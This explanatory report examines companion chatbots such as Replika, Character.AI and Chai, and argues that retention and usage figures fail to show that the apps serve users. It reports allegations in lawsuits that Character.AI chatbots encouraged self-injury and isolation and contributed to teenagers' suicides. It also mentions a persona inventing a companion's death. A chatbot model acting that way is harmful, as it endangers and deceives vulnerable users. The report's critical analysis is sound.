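# Companion chatbots: heavy use, documented harm, and what user retention shows

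## Companion chatbots and the people who use them

A companion chatbot is an AI product designed for, or widely used for, friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. The user types or speaks to a named character, which replies and keeps the same personality over days and months. Replika, Character.AI and Chai are among the best known. Appfigures, an app market tracker, counted 220 million downloads of such apps worldwide by July 2025 and about $221 million in consumer spending, according to Jain's *Strengthening Bonds Or Selling Solitude?* (2026). That is about a dollar per download, far less than the price of a subscription, so most downloads can't have led to a payment.

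People bring a question or a task to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and the conversation ends when the answer is good enough. A companion has no task to finish. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) adds that companions respond with empathy where assistants stay neutral, and that their makers build them to support a long-term bond. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adopts a wider definition that includes robots but is based on the same ability to "establish and maintain long-term relationships with users".

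Companion chatbots differ from general-purpose assistants in a few features. The companion keeps one persona, with a fixed name, backstory and way of talking. The app stores details from earlier conversations, so the companion can ask about a sick mother or last week's job interview. Much of the talk is about feelings, including feelings the character claims to have. On Character.AI and Chai, other users have written most of the characters, so a newcomer browses something closer to a library of fiction than a single product. The two categories overlap, since people can also give ChatGPT a name and a personality, and Replika now has internet access.

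### Three products

Luka, a company in San Francisco, released Replika, the oldest of these chatbots, in 2017. Replika's website presents it as an AI friend for everyday life. The user creates a single companion, chooses its looks and personality, and talks with it by text, voice or video call. A complete rebuild in 2026 added a new memory system, and Replika's page in Apple's app store, which rates the app 18+, also advertises check-ins that the app sends unprompted. The software directory entry *Replika AI Companion*, with prices last checked on 3 December 2026, lists a limit of around 100 messages on the free plan; a Plus subscription costs $79.99 a year and Max $89.99. Replika's help pages, which call the subscription Replika Pro, say its benefits include setting the relationship to "Romantic Partner" and seeing messages and photos, including romantic selfies, without blurring. Users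 can also buy gems, a currency for Replika's in-app store. Estimates of the number of users vary widely. The company claims more than 42 million but does not define "users", while De Freitas gives 2.5 million. The larger number probably counts everyone who ever signed up.

Two engineers who had left Google founded Character.AI in November 2021, according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Users create a character by entering a name, a voice, a description and a greeting, then publish it for others to talk to, according to Dent's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (2026). Chatting is free. A subscription called c.ai+ removes advertisements and adds better memory and the newest models, and in April 2026 it cost $9.99 a month or $94.99 a year, according to Wyse's *Character.AI pricing, features, company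 info, and alternatives* (2026). The company introduced advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, according to court papers summarised in Playtech's *Character AI a ajuns în faliment* (2026). When a user complained about advertisements in the middle of chats, the company replied on Google Play's *Character AI* page that the service is expensive to run. The court papers support this, showing that the company spent about $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, some $7 million a month, while its revenue had reached only $5.3 million a month by August. It filed for bankruptcy in October. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* (2026) puts its active users at the time at roughly 12 million, while De Freitas gives 28 million. The gap may reflect lost users, a different way of counting, or both.

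Chai Research's app, Chai, appeared in the early 2020s and works much like Character.AI. Users write characters and chat with ones that others have written. In February 2026 the company announced annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) of $70 million, three times that of a year earlier. According to De Freitas, Chai has 4 million users. At its August rate, Character.AI would earn about $64 million a year, so Chai seems to earn slightly more from far fewer people, though the two user counts may not measure the same thing.

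How a product makes money affects what its maker wants from users. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for three hours, and longer conversations cost the company more in computing, so the company needs the subscriber to renew rather than to talk longer. A company funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay. Both kinds of company stop earning money from a user who leaves.

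### How a persona's reply comes about

Each character runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one, usually with a little randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this step dozens or hundreds of times to produce a reply.

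The model's replies sound like a particular character because of the text the app gives it. Suppose a user has created Marta, a retired ship's captain with a dry sense of humour, and now types that the day has been awful. The app adds this message to the end of a longer document. The document starts with Marta's description and any rules the company imposes, followed by notes saved from earlier conversations (the user has a brother in hospital) and the most recent part of the chat. A likely continuation of that document is something a dry old captain would say to a person with a brother in hospital, and the app displays this as Marta's reply.

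The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. A companion's memory is text that the app saves and adds back to the model's input. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so older conversation drops out unless the app has kept a note of it. One Replika subscriber complains in an app store review that the companion forgets things they have just discussed and offers breakfast at four in the afternoon. A language model has no clock, so it can use the time of day only if the app supplies it.

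A persona's statements about itself are the same kind of continuation, though they don't feel that way to the reader. Another reviewer, worried because a Replika companion had said it was bored and lonely, tried to create a second one to keep it company. The new character announced that the first had died. The reviewer panicked and felt guilty, then went back and found the old companion still there. The model had simply generated a plausible line of drama.

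Companies also shape the model itself. After it has learned from general text, developers train it further to make replies that score well on some measure more likely. The measure may be human raters' judgments of whether a reply is helpful or safe, or users' behaviour, such as whether they send another message. If the company retrains the model or replaces it with a cheaper one, a character's voice can change even though its description stays the same. Character.AI simplified the models behind some conversations to save money, according to Playtech. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* (2026) describes users in open revolt over the app's advertisements and limits who also complain of changes to its models.

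### Who uses them, and for what

The most solid figures for adults come from the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from that February. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel and reports results for the whole adult population. About half of adults used chatbots of any kind, one in ten had used one for emotional support or advice, and 4% had used one for companionship. Age makes a large difference, according to Pew's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026).

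| Share of US adults who ever | All | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| use Character.AI | 3% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| use a chatbot for companionship | 4% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| use a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| use a chatbot for fun or entertainment | 25% | 33% | 36% | 20% | 7% |

Other surveys give much larger numbers, and much of the difference comes from how the questions are worded. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, 35% had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. Respondents decided what counted as a companion app, and some may have included ChatGPT. Six months earlier, Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025) found that only 6% of adults had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot.

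*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), which reports an Elon University survey from May, classes 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users". To qualify, a person had to use a language model and to have turned to it in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was entertainment, so someone who had asked ChatGPT for a limerick would count. The group's motives are more informative than its size, and Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the survey, list them in their full tables. Two thirds had used AI for entertainment, 38% for advice on personal matters and 32% to discuss their feelings. Fewer had used it because they felt lonely (20%), to role-play scenarios (17%) or for romantic chat (9%). Those who used it out of loneliness make up a little over 5% of internet-using adults, which is close to Pew's 4% for companionship, and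 those who used it for romantic chat make up between 2% and 3%. Despite their very different headline figures, the two surveys thus agree fairly well that about one in twenty American adults seeks company from a chatbot.

Men in the Elon sample were more likely than women to report role-play (21% vs. 12%) and romantic chat (11% vs. 6%), while women were more likely to report discussing their feelings (37% vs. 28%). Among the least sociable respondents, 29% had used AI when lonely, compared with 15% of the most sociable. A one-time survey can't show whether solitary people are more drawn to chatbots or become more solitary by using them.

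Few of these people were using a dedicated companion app. Rainie and Husser found that 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% Character.AI, and only 1% used Character.AI more than any other chatbot. Much of the companionship that American adults find in software therefore comes from products sold as assistants, which is why this report defines companion chatbots by wide use as well as by design. Findings about Replika's subscribers may not hold for someone who occasionally confides in ChatGPT. The American surveys also miss users in developing economies, which account for 55% of Character.AI's downloads, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026).

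### The dispute over heavy use

Some people use companion chatbots for hours a day. De Freitas describes an interview study of 14 Replika users who talked with their companions daily, in sessions that ran from minutes to hours. Some kept the app open while they worked, and others used it at lunch or bedtime. According to US states' court filings cited by Infobae, Character.AI's monthly users spend an average of 120 minutes a day on the platform. Many users speak warmly of their chatbots. "AI is my only real buddy that won't betray me," one respondent wrote in the Elon survey. Another, isolated by poor health, relied on AI for company. A third was more detached, writing that AI does not care but "is good at making me feel like it does", and "That's what it is paid to do."

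Other people describe the same products as dangerous. Families have sued Character.AI, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it, and the company and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle several of the suits, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Researchers and some users report dependence, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that displaces things they need or value. In a June 2026 Pew survey, 39% of US adults thought that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought the reverse, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026).

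Sellers and critics of companion chatbots both cite the millions of people who keep using them, sellers as proof that the products help people and critics as proof that people find them hard to quit. On its store page, Replika invites readers to join the "millions" who have found that the right AI helps them move forward in life. In a complaint against Character.AI, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the product encourages self-injury and isolation, and in the next paragraph cites its more than 20 million monthly users.

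## The argument that returning users are well-served users

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the sellers' case in *Mark Zuckerberg*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel asked how relationships with AI friends and therapists could stay healthy, Zuckerberg replied, "People use stuff that's valuable for them." He added that observers who disapprove of something another person finds valuable are usually wrong and just haven't worked out yet how it helps.

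The reply skips several steps. For a companion chatbot, the evidence is retention, the share of people who start using a product and are still using it a stated number of days later. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Retention figures describe the people who tried the product.
2. Those people return for what the product gives them, and not because its maker has made leaving hard.
3. What they repeatedly do is what they want on reflection.
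4. They are competent to choose and know what they are choosing.
5. A product that gives people what they want serves them.

Therefore a product that keeps its users serves the people who tried it.

In this argument, a product serves people if it leaves them better off than they would have been without it. Observation can test premises 1 to 4, and any of them may fail for a given app. The figures may leave out people who quit early, notifications may bring users back, people can keep using an app out of habit after the wish that led them to it has gone, and some users are thirteen. Premise 5, however, is a claim about what makes a life go well, and usage data alone could never confirm it.

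The argument still has force. Answering a survey takes little effort, and people misremember, flatter themselves and guess at what the interviewer wants to hear. Someone ashamed of having an AI girlfriend may call the app worthless and open it again that evening. Returning takes time, and a subscriber who renews has paid to keep using the app. Economists turned to choices for a related reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* recounts that pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, so economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from people's choices. This is the idea of revealed preference. Zuckerberg used the phrase when he told Patel that Meta steers its AI by what users report, what they say they want and what their revealed preferences are.

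Outsiders are also poor judges of other people's company. Zuckerberg, quoting figures from memory, said the average American has fewer than three friends and would like about fifteen. A critic with many friends may not see how much an evening's conversation matters to someone with few. Patel called himself pretty libertarian on such matters, but he wasn't sure that people who use TikTok would say they were happy with the time they spend on it. Zuckerberg answered that people have a good sense of what they want.

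### What a choice shows about welfare

Patel's doubt is an old one in economics. In 1977 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen complained that economic theory uses a single ranking of each person's options to describe four things: the person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done, and their actual behaviour. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" Sen asked, in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. He thought a person with no use for these distinctions must be a bit of a fool. The distinctions matter for companion users. Someone who opens the app because the character said it was lonely is acting out of kindness, on an idea of what they ought to do, so the visit is weak evidence that the conversation is good for them.

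The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable" in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023). He takes a preference to be a person's overall comparative judgment of the alternatives, based on everything that matters to them. Such a judgment can't be read directly from behaviour, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. Two people may prefer equally strongly not to hurt anyone, but if only one of them believes that a chatbot suffers when its user stays away, only that one will open the app out of pity.

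Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, also criticises attempts to define welfare by preferences, but he thinks policy-makers can sometimes treat what people prefer as evidence of what is good for them. Doctors similarly find a thermometer useful without defining health as a normal temperature. The philosopher Gil Hersch objects, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, that Hausman's account supports preference-based measures no more than it supports any other measure of well-being, so policy-makers can't use it to choose between measures that disagree. With companion apps the measures may well disagree, since a user's visits can go up while sleep goes down. Under Hersch's objection, choices can still be evidence, but a company can't put retention ahead of the other measures simply because retention records choices.

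In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to keep choice as the standard while accepting that people choose differently in different circumstances. Under their strict test, option x beats option y for a person only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose that someone who could either chat or go to bed at midnight chats on most nights and goes to bed on others. Neither option beats the other on this test, so we can't tell from the choices which is better for that person.

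To reach a verdict in such cases, an analyst has to exclude some choices, and Bernheim and Rangel require evidence that the person misunderstood the options when making them, through inattention, faulty memory, a bad forecast or slow learning. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by a car coming from the right, which nobody thinks the visitors wanted. In the more serious case of addiction, they argue that repeated use of a drug makes the brain mispredict rewards in the presence of anything the user associates with the drug. Choices made near those cues are then poor guides to welfare, and choices made away from them, such as advance commitments, are better guides. Whether a companion chatbot's bedtime message ever works like such a cue is a factual question about dependence.

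Bernheim and Rangel don't assume that the cool-headed choice is always the right one. A person might plan in the afternoon to go to bed early, then prefer at midnight to talk. One could favor the afternoon choice because it is free of temptation, or equally favor the midnight choice because only then does the person feel what the conversation is worth. Asking the person which choice should count doesn't resolve the conflict, since they must answer at a distance from the experience, just as they did in the afternoon. Accepting or rejecting premise 3 therefore requires evidence beyond the log.

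### Two users with the same log

Suppose Ruth and Owen use the same companion app. Over ninety days, each opens it at half past eleven on 78 evenings and talks until one. Each log also has three four-day gaps.

Ruth has an illness that keeps her at home. Talking to the companion has given her some practice at conversation and the nerve to invite old friends round, and she now sees them more often than she has in years. The gaps in her use are from when a friend came to stay. She has nowhere to be in the morning and sleeps until nine. Owen gets up at six for work and is tired all day. He has decided to quit three times, and each time he deleted the app and reinstalled it on the fifth evening. The company counts both as retained users and has no way to tell their cases apart.

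Philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being into the three types that Derek Parfit set out in 1984. The first holds that what is best for a person is what makes their life happiest, the second that it is what best fulfils their desires throughout life, and the third that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Parfit's definitions but argues for a broader classification.

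Premise 5 comes from the desire-based account, so it is most likely to hold there. In the simplest version, a person is better off whenever they get what they want at the moment, so Ruth and Owen both benefit from talking at half past eleven, when they both want to. Another version adds up fulfilled desires over a whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Parfit's that is a problem for this version. A free, unlimited drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for it every morning. Taking it up would create thousands of desires and fulfil every one, yet hardly anyone sees a reason to start. To avoid this result, desire theorists give more weight to what people want for their lives as a whole. Owen wants to be someone who sleeps, so on this version the app serves him badly each time it gives him the conversation he wants at half past eleven.

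Sen's work also complicates Ruth's case. He warned that people with few options may adapt by expecting less, so that their choices stop showing their real interests. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, summarises the idea in order to dispute it. A housebound woman who is content with a chatbot and has stopped hoping for visitors would fit Sen's description. Some desire theorists therefore ask what a person would want if fully informed about the alternatives. Ruth does better on this test than she would have a year ago, because she now has friends to compare the companion with and still returns to it.

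A hedonist judges a life only by how it feels. Jeremy Bentham, the classic hedonist, measured an experience by its duration and intensity, but an app's log records only duration. If Owen's enjoyment of his ninety minutes outweighs the next day's tiredness and self-reproach, the app serves him, no matter how often he has tried to quit. If he returns mainly to stop feeling restless, it probably doesn't. A hedonist also fully counts the comfort of feeling loved by a character, whether or not the love is returned.

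Many people find that hard to accept, and Robert Nozick's experience machine explains why. The machine would give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, without their knowing they were attached to it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things and be a certain way, as well as have experiences. A companion chatbot is a milder case because its users can stop, at least in principle, and many know what they are talking to, like the Elon respondent who wrote that AI does not care. Nozick's worry applies most to a user who has come to believe the character's declarations.

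On the account that lists objective goods, such as health and friendship, Ruth is better off because she has more friendship, and Owen is worse off because he sleeps less. The value of the conversations themselves depends on whether a chatbot can be a friend. If friendship needs two parties who care about each other, the conversations add no friendship to either life, and Ruth's gain comes from the people who visit her. Critics call such lists elitist because they credit people with goods they may neither want nor enjoy. A hybrid account addresses this objection by counting a listed good as a benefit only when the person also wants or enjoys it. The result is the same for these two users, because Ruth likes her visitors and Owen would love a night's sleep.

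So each account can distinguish Ruth from Owen, but only with facts that aren't in the company's log. The accounts disagree about a version of Owen who is just as tired but loves every minute and never wishes to stop. He may well count as well served under hedonism and most desire accounts. On an objective list that includes health, the lost sleep makes him worse off whatever he thinks of it. Premise 5 is therefore defensible only on some accounts of well-being, and even there "what people want" has to mean informed and considered wants. The argument then depends mostly on premises 3 and 4.

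A product serves people well if it leaves them better off than they would have been without it. A user's return shows only that they chose the product over whatever else they could do that evening. If a user's friends have stopped calling because he never answers the phone while using the app at night, the app becomes more appealing by comparison even though it has made his life worse.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

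Owen behaves as though two people shared his account. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of that situation. The paper is about social media, where a user sees a stream of posts or videos, but the items in the stream could equally be a companion's replies.

The reflective self gets an average value of v from each reply while it is interested, and after each reply it stays interested with probability q. Staying on the app also means giving up W, the value of spending the same time elsewhere. The impulsive self acts without weighing these values. With probability p, a reply is tempting enough that the user continues to the next one without deciding to. The reflective self can choose to leave only when this doesn't happen. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after snacks such as potato chips that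 people keep eating when they no longer want them.

On average the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) replies. The impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) more, which bring no value and still cost W each. This gives two formulas:

Length of a session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, the reflective self stays away altogether. To see how the two quantities differ, let W be 1, v be 1.5 and q be 0.9, values chosen only for easy arithmetic. The reflective self then wants ten replies, each worth half a unit more than the alternative.

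| Moreishness (p) | Replies per session | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

In one numerical example, as a company makes its replies more tempting, sessions grow by half while their value to the user falls to zero. If the replies become any more tempting, the user quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, whatever the numbers, when only moreishness changes, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with a value of exactly zero.

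Now suppose the company had improved the conversation, so that the reflective self wants fifteen replies and the impulsive self never interferes. Sessions are again fifteen replies long, but each is worth 7.5. The log looks the same in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the company wants its users to be happy, but it can still go wrong, like a host who refills an empty bowl of chips on the assumption that the guests want more.

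Longer use isn't always a bad sign, even in the model. More tempting material may also be more enjoyable on reflection, so value to users can rise with use before it falls. When no material is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a company that maximises use does nearly the best it can for users.

The model also gives a defender of the five-premise argument some support, because it undermines session length as a sign of benefit more than it undermines retention. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app and correctly foresees how long the impulsive self will stay. On these assumptions, nobody returns to something that they expect to leave them worse off. Even then, retention can't show how much good a visit does, because a user who gains five units and one who gains a tenth of a unit will both be back the next day.

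The assumptions may not suit companion apps, though. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss media embedded in other platforms, which people come across without having chosen to visit, and a companion's message on a phone's lock screen might similarly bypass the reflective self. Their model also leaves out habit formation, including how past use of an addictive thing changes what a person later wants, and it holds W fixed. Suppose a fifteen-reply session is worth nothing to Owen, and then his other evenings lose half their worth because his friends have drifted away. With W at 0.5, the formula now gives the same session a value of 7.5. Owen has a stronger reason to return because the rest of his life has got worse, even though the app has not improved.

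A video can start by itself, but a chatbot user has to type or say something to get another reply. This difference favours the apps, because each turn gives the reflective self a chance to stop. In an extension of the model, Kleinberg and colleagues suppose that having to choose the next item interrupts the impulsive self, though previews can trigger it again. The model is theoretical and gives no estimate of how strongly a companion's replies tempt users to continue, but it shows that rising engagement is consistent with both a better product and a worse one.

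### The charge of paternalism

A defender of companion apps may find all this condescending. Most people who worry about chatbots have friends, reasonable health and somewhere to go in the evening, so they compare the app with their own evenings instead of with an empty flat. Respectable people once had similar worries about young women reading novels. Critics can also dismiss one choice after another as adaptive, uninformed or impulsive, with no obvious point at which a choice would count as evidence against them. IEA has a similar disagreement with Sen, and defends the traditional liberal view that choices are a reasonable sign of what people value. Even if a critic is right about Owen's sleep, that doesn't make his nights anyone else's business. Adults are free to run their own lives, even badly, and may prefer conversation to rest.

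Much of this is right, and it makes a good case against banning companion apps for adults, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the apps serve their users. A theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone can hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and also believe that nobody may interfere with how they live, and on some readings John Stuart Mill came close to holding both views. Owen can go on talking until one even if we deny that his visits prove a benefit, but the company has to find better evidence before it says that it has done him good.

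Owen's own choices also give reason to doubt that the app serves him well, because he deleted it three times. When Bernheim and Rangel leave out suspect choices, they insist that every evaluation still respect at least some of what the person chose. A company that counts Owen's three returns and ignores his three deletions is also picking among his choices, and it earns money from the ones it picks.

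The reply doesn't apply to a contented Owen who never tried to stop. A critic who thinks he is badly served can't point to anything he has done, and has to claim that sleep is good for him whatever he wants. In practice, the liberal has the better answer here, which is to tell him what is known about sleep and then leave him alone. Bernheim and Rangel do allow a more paternalistic approach when nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as in severe dementia or early childhood. They suggest asking what similar people with sound judgment would choose. How far this approach applies to older children, such as a fifteen-year-old on Character.AI, depends on how well teenagers judge such products.

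### From good results to the right to decide

If the argument did succeed, however, and some companion app left its users better off, its maker might claim the right to decide how the companion behaves, such as whether it flirts, what it remembers, and when a cheaper model takes over the old character. The maker might reason that since its users are doing well, it must be making these decisions well and should be allowed to keep doing so.

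Political theorists call this kind of reasoning output legitimacy, or legitimacy through results, drawing on the work of the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) argues that a legitimating argument has to explain why people have a moral duty to obey collective decisions that go against their own preferences. He finds two such arguments in Abraham Lincoln's phrases about government by the people and for the people. Decisions may bind because they express what the governed want, or because they serve the common interest by dealing with problems that people can't solve alone, through markets or by voluntary cooperation.

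A companion app fits this badly because it is a market product that no user has a duty to obey. Replika's maker has the right to change Replika because it owns the software and users accepted its terms. It would have the same right if the product did them no good. Good results don't strengthen that right or expand it into a larger claim, such as that users who object to a change are wrong to object.

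Ownership may be enough to justify small decisions. Scharpf (2003) argues in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that a decision needs more justification when the people it overrides have more at stake. Someone who chats with a pirate character twice a month loses little when an update changes the pirate's voice, but for a person who confides in one companion every night, the same update alters something close to the centre of their life. They can leave, but only by giving up the character they wanted to keep.

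For decisions as weighty as that, good results would not be enough even by Scharpf's standard. His idea of government for the people includes protection against governors who serve themselves, and democracies provide that protection through individual rights, independent courts and officials who answer to voters. Scharpf adds that strength in one respect can't fully make up for weakness in another. A companion company's users have no vote on its decisions, such as Character.AI's cost-saving switch to simpler models. Other theorists would give results even less weight. De Jongh and Theuns (2017) reject as specious the idea that better performance makes the European Union's institutions more democratic.

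Someone attached to a companion usually can't take it to another provider. This weakens the argument a company might make that its users vote for it by coming back every day, because a vote requires a choice between alternatives. Users who stay after an unwelcome change may have come to accept the change, or they may have nowhere else to find that character.

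## What retention measures and whom it leaves out

The argument's first premise is that retention figures describe the people who tried the product. Companies and journalists cite several measures as evidence that users stay, but these don't all describe the same people.

To calculate retention, an analyst takes everyone who first used an app on a given day (a cohort) and counts how many of them use it X days later.

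Day-X retention = people in the cohort who use the app on day X ÷ everyone in the cohort

If 1,000 people start using an app on 1 March and 100 of them open it on 31 March, Day-30 retention is 10%. A retention curve plots this percentage for each day after the start, and it typically falls steeply in the first days and then levels off. Some analysts count only people who return on exactly the given day, while others count anyone who returns on that day or later. A user who skips day 30 because a friend is visiting, then opens the app on day 31, counts as lost under the first rule and retained under the second.

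Churn starts from the people who are already using the app.

Monthly churn = people who used the app last month but not this month ÷ everyone who used it last month

This denominator includes both people who joined last week and people who joined years ago. Owen has quit three times but is never counted as churn, because each attempt lasted four days and he used the app during the rest of the month.

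The ratio of daily to monthly users measures how often people come.

Daily users ÷ monthly users = average days of use per monthly user ÷ days in the month

If the ratio of daily to monthly active users is 0.5, the average monthly user opens the app on half the days. Neither count includes someone who left last month.

Session length is the time between opening the app and leaving it. Minutes per active user is the total time spent in the app in a day divided by the number of users, usually counting only those who used it that day. Counting all monthly users instead gives a smaller average, often much smaller.

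Minutes per monthly user = minutes per daily user × (daily users ÷ monthly users)

A product can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Someone might use a weather app for only a minute a day but keep it for years. Companion apps tend to show the opposite pattern. In a study of how these apps respond to goodbyes, De Freitas and colleagues remark that many have sessions as long as those of gaming platforms but high long-term churn. Microsoft's Copilot did badly on both measures in June 2025, with daily users averaging four minutes a day and churn above 50%, according to *Character.AI and ChatGPT are taking share of screen* (2025), a newsletter from the app-tracking firm Apptopia.

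### A thousand new users

Suppose 1,000 people start using a companion app in the same month, 900 of them for 10 minutes a day and 100 for 120 minutes. The mean is 21 minutes a day, though nobody in the group uses the app for that long. Over the next three months, the light users gradually leave, the heavy users stay, and nobody changes their daily use while they remain.

| Months since start | Light users | Heavy users | Mean minutes a day | Share of the 1,000 still there |
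|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 21 | 100% |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 37.5 | 40% |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 65 | 20% |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 120 | 10% |

After three months, nine in ten of the people who tried the app have left, and total use has fallen by 43%. Yet the company can truthfully announce that its users spend two hours a day on the app, nearly six times as long as at the start.

New sign-ups can hide these losses. If another 1,000 people with the same habits join every month, then after a year 12,000 people have tried the app and 2,500 are using it. Of those, 1,200 are heavy users and 1,300 are light users who joined recently. Monthly users have risen from 1,000 to 2,500 and average use from 21 minutes to 63. Investors could take both increases as signs of success, although the app loses 90% of each month's newcomers.

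Premise 1 is true of Day-X retention in a narrow sense, because the denominator includes everyone who started. It is false of active users and minutes per day, which cover only people who still use the app. A defender who cites Day-X retention as evidence that the app serves those who return should, by the same reasoning, accept the other 900 people's absence as evidence that it did not serve them.

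### Users who appear only as churn

People stop using a companion app for many reasons, so their leaving doesn't by itself show whether it helped or harmed them. One user may find a partner, another may no longer be able to afford the subscription, and a third may be frightened by how much the character has come to matter. Character.AI also shut some people out when it barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. All of them appear in the company's data as accounts with no further visits.

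A study of only current users will therefore give a distorted picture of an app's effects. Suppose an app leaves 100 of its 1,000 new users better off, 100 worse off and 800 much as they were. The 800 lose interest and leave, while 90 of those who are better off and 10 of those who are worse off stay. A survey of the remaining 100 would find that 90% are better off, even though the app has harmed as many people as it has helped.

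The distortion can also go the other way, so that the remaining users are worse off than the group that started. Someone who turned to a companion after a bereavement may stop once the worst is over because they got what they needed, while a person who has become dependent stays. A company can't determine the direction or size of the error from the log alone. It would have to contact the people who left, and some of them can no longer answer.

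Some of the families suing Character.AI allege that its chatbots contributed to the suicides of two children, according to *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, an October 2026 report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Retention figures do not distinguish a user who died from one who got bored. Among millions of accounts, two becoming inactive would not change any percentage that a company might publish. Retention is therefore a particularly poor way to detect rare, severe harm.

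### The published figures

None of the three companies appears to have published a retention curve, and there seems to be no public curve for companion apps as a category. Chai's published experiments report how retention changed between versions of its app, but they don't give a retention curve. Firms such as Apptopia estimate churn from outside, using their own definitions. People arguing about these products nearly always quote counts of active users and minutes per day.

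A crude substitute is to compare how many people ever signed up with how many are active now. The company's own figure of 42 million can serve as Replika's total sign-ups. *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, by the investor-research firm Sacra, gives roughly 2 million monthly users, close to De Freitas's figure. On these numbers, about one in twenty people who ever tried Replika still use it. The comparison mixes people who joined last month with people who joined in 2017 and counts someone with two accounts twice, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

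In the bankruptcy case, state attorneys general counted more than 21 million American Character.AI accounts, while the platform had about 12 million monthly users worldwide, according to Infobae. Even if all of those users were American, about 9 million of the American accounts would be idle. The true number must be much higher, since more than half of the app's downloads come from developing economies.

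Older counts of Character.AI's monthly users barely vary. Sacra gives about 20 million for early 2024, PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* gives 20 million for February 2025, and the Kentucky Attorney General alleged "over 20 million" in January 2026. It seems more likely that people kept repeating an old number than that the total barely moved for two years. If they did, the drop to 12 million may have begun well before the bankruptcy.

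The much-quoted figure of 120 minutes a day comes from the same dispute. Infobae attributes both this figure and the 12 million to an objection that the states filed on 20 November 2026. CNA had already reported two hours a day after the first hearing in October, so the figure probably came from the company's own court papers. Infobae gives the average for monthly users, while CNA gives it for "active users", which could mean people active on a given day.

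An average of 120 minutes a day across all 12 million monthly users would come to 24 million hours of conversation every day. If only a third of them opened the app on a typical day, those people would each have to spend six hours on it. The figure is much more likely to be an average for people on the days they use the app. In that case, with the same one third, the average monthly user spends 40 minutes a day talking with fictional characters, which is still a lot.

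Earlier estimates of time spent also differ. In mid-2025, Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, said its 20 million monthly users spent an average of 80 minutes a day on it, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. That was more than Instagram's average (70 minutes) and slightly less than YouTube's (84). Apptopia estimated almost two and a half hours a day that summer, with about 8 million monthly users of the mobile app. Its count leaves out people who used only the website, which could explain part of the gap because they may be more casual users.

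If the company's figures are right, average daily use rose from 80 minutes to 120 while the number of users fell by two fifths. This doesn't show that anyone became more engaged, let alone better served, because the average also rises when light users leave. If the 8 million people who left had averaged 20 minutes a day, their departure alone would have raised the average from 80 minutes to 120, without any remaining user talking for longer. The real change was surely more complicated, since new people joined and the two figures may use different definitions.

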